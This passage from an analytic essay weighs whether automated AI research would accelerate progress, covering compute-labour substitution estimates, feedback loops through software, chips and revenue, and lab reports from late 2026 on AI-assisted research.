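The estimates of σ come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas automated research could raise it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of hiring more factory workers, not of making workers cleverer or faster at thinking. Davidson reports a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best. Studies of longer periods find higher values of σ, perhaps because companies reorganise to suit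 the inputs they have, which automated researchers might do within weeks.

Davidson also disputes that the number of experiments would stay fixed. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Skeptics can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models count. But the number of those that companies could run has fallen over the past decade, because the computation in the largest training runs has grown faster than the world's supply of AI computing. Algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is Davidson's best argument because it uses the history of AI itself, although growing research staffs may have hidden some of the effect of having fewer large experiments.

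Davidson thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, and that the difference matters little in the early stages. But the difference seems to matter under the formula, because a thousand times as much labour makes research 32 times as fast at ρ = 0 and only 10 times as fast at ρ = −0.2. Davidson gave a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training computation 100,000-fold within a year.

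A reader of Davidson's post raised a deeper criticism, that the ceiling depends on where one starts. In a world with today's computers but only one slow researcher, Bob, someone who applied the formula with equal weights would conclude that billions of brilliant researchers could work only a few times faster than Bob.

If companies spend efficiently, the weight γ should therefore equal the share of research spending that goes on computing. Raising γ from one half to two thirds lowers the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 from 32 to 7.6. This correction strengthens the skeptics' case for any given σ. But if the two inputs were strong complements, computing's share of spending should have fallen as computing became cheaper. Labour's share fell instead, which is evidence for a higher σ.

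Bottlenecks can also arise within the software. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary parts, where AI improves only one. If each part uses half the computing power, perfecting one can at most double overall efficiency. Progress might speed up for a while, probably in work that is easy to check, then stall until AI could improve the other part. Chan and colleagues note that training data could also hold back progress.

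### Loops through chips and the economy

The discussion so far has treated the stock of chips as fixed, but better AI could also help to design, build and pay for chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two kinds of feedback. In the technological loop, progress in one field of research helps others. For example, better software designs better chips, which can run more AI researchers working on software. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research.

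The loops reinforce one another, so several weak ones can together produce acceleration. Imagine that a 1% rise in the level of software raises the absolute rate of software progress by 0.8% and of chip progress by 0.3%. A 1% rise in the level of chips does 0.7% for chips and 0.3% for software. Alone, each field slows down, because its effect on itself is below 1%. Together they accelerate if the product of the two shortfalls is smaller than the product of the two cross-effects:

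(1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.7) < 0.3 × 0.3.

The left side is 0.06 and the right side is 0.09, so they do. For more than two fields, Davidson and colleagues put all the effects in a matrix. Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of the loops, exceeds 1.

In one simulation, fully automating software research, with only 5% automation elsewhere, leads to infinite output within six years. Small amounts of automation outside software can matter a great deal. Bottlenecks do not reverse this result if automation spreads fast enough, but that is a strong condition.

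Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself: 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The high r for chips supports this order. The same chip record shows that chip research had high returns for decades, though Thorstad uses it as evidence against acceleration. The obstacle to acceleration is that chip research also needs factories and machines, which do not multiply when chips improve.

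The order is reversed for speed, since new software can spread within a company in days, while Thorstad points out that more hardware requires mines, factories and power plants. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the economic loops to be slower. They report that local opposition caused at least 20 American data centre projects to be cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

A version of the economic loop already operates inside AI companies, which use revenue from better models to buy chips. Cunningham and colleagues extend their test by adding terms for such loops to the original product. Software contributes 0.56, so the other loops would have to contribute 0.44 for the total to reach 1. If computing has a weight of two thirds in research and chip purchases rise in line with revenue, each index point would have to raise revenue by about 4%.

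AI companies' revenue may be growing fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of research. It has roughly tripled each year while the leading index score rose by about 14 points a year, or about 8% growth in revenue per point. But much of that growth came from customers adopting AI that already existed, and investors supply more of the companies' budgets than revenue does. The industry as a whole also cannot buy more chips than factories make, even though a single company can get more by outbidding others.

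### What the laboratories reported in late 2026

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. Both can be true if the remaining human tasks delay the rest. The findings do not show that AI contributed little, because when research gets harder, AI can add a lot of effort and only keep progress from slowing.

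In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes this as AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors. Such help can be a major factor even if the feedback product is well below 1, so the statement is compatible with the October report. The effect may also have grown in the weeks between the report and the interview. The article gives no figure that would distinguish the two explanations, and the head of an AI company has an interest in describing its progress as fast.

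According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic had reported earlier in the year that the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But writing code is only one part of AI research, and eight times as much code may not bring eight times as much progress.

The share of research that AI leads would be more informative. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI led almost none of a laboratory's research at first and a quarter of it six months later. If people did as much research as before, and the AI-led work was additional and equally valuable, total research would have grown by about a third. The index rises 14 points a year, or 7 in six months, so research would have grown by about 4% per point, far below the 15% threshold. For growth to average 15% per point over the next six months, AI's share would have to reach about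 75%.
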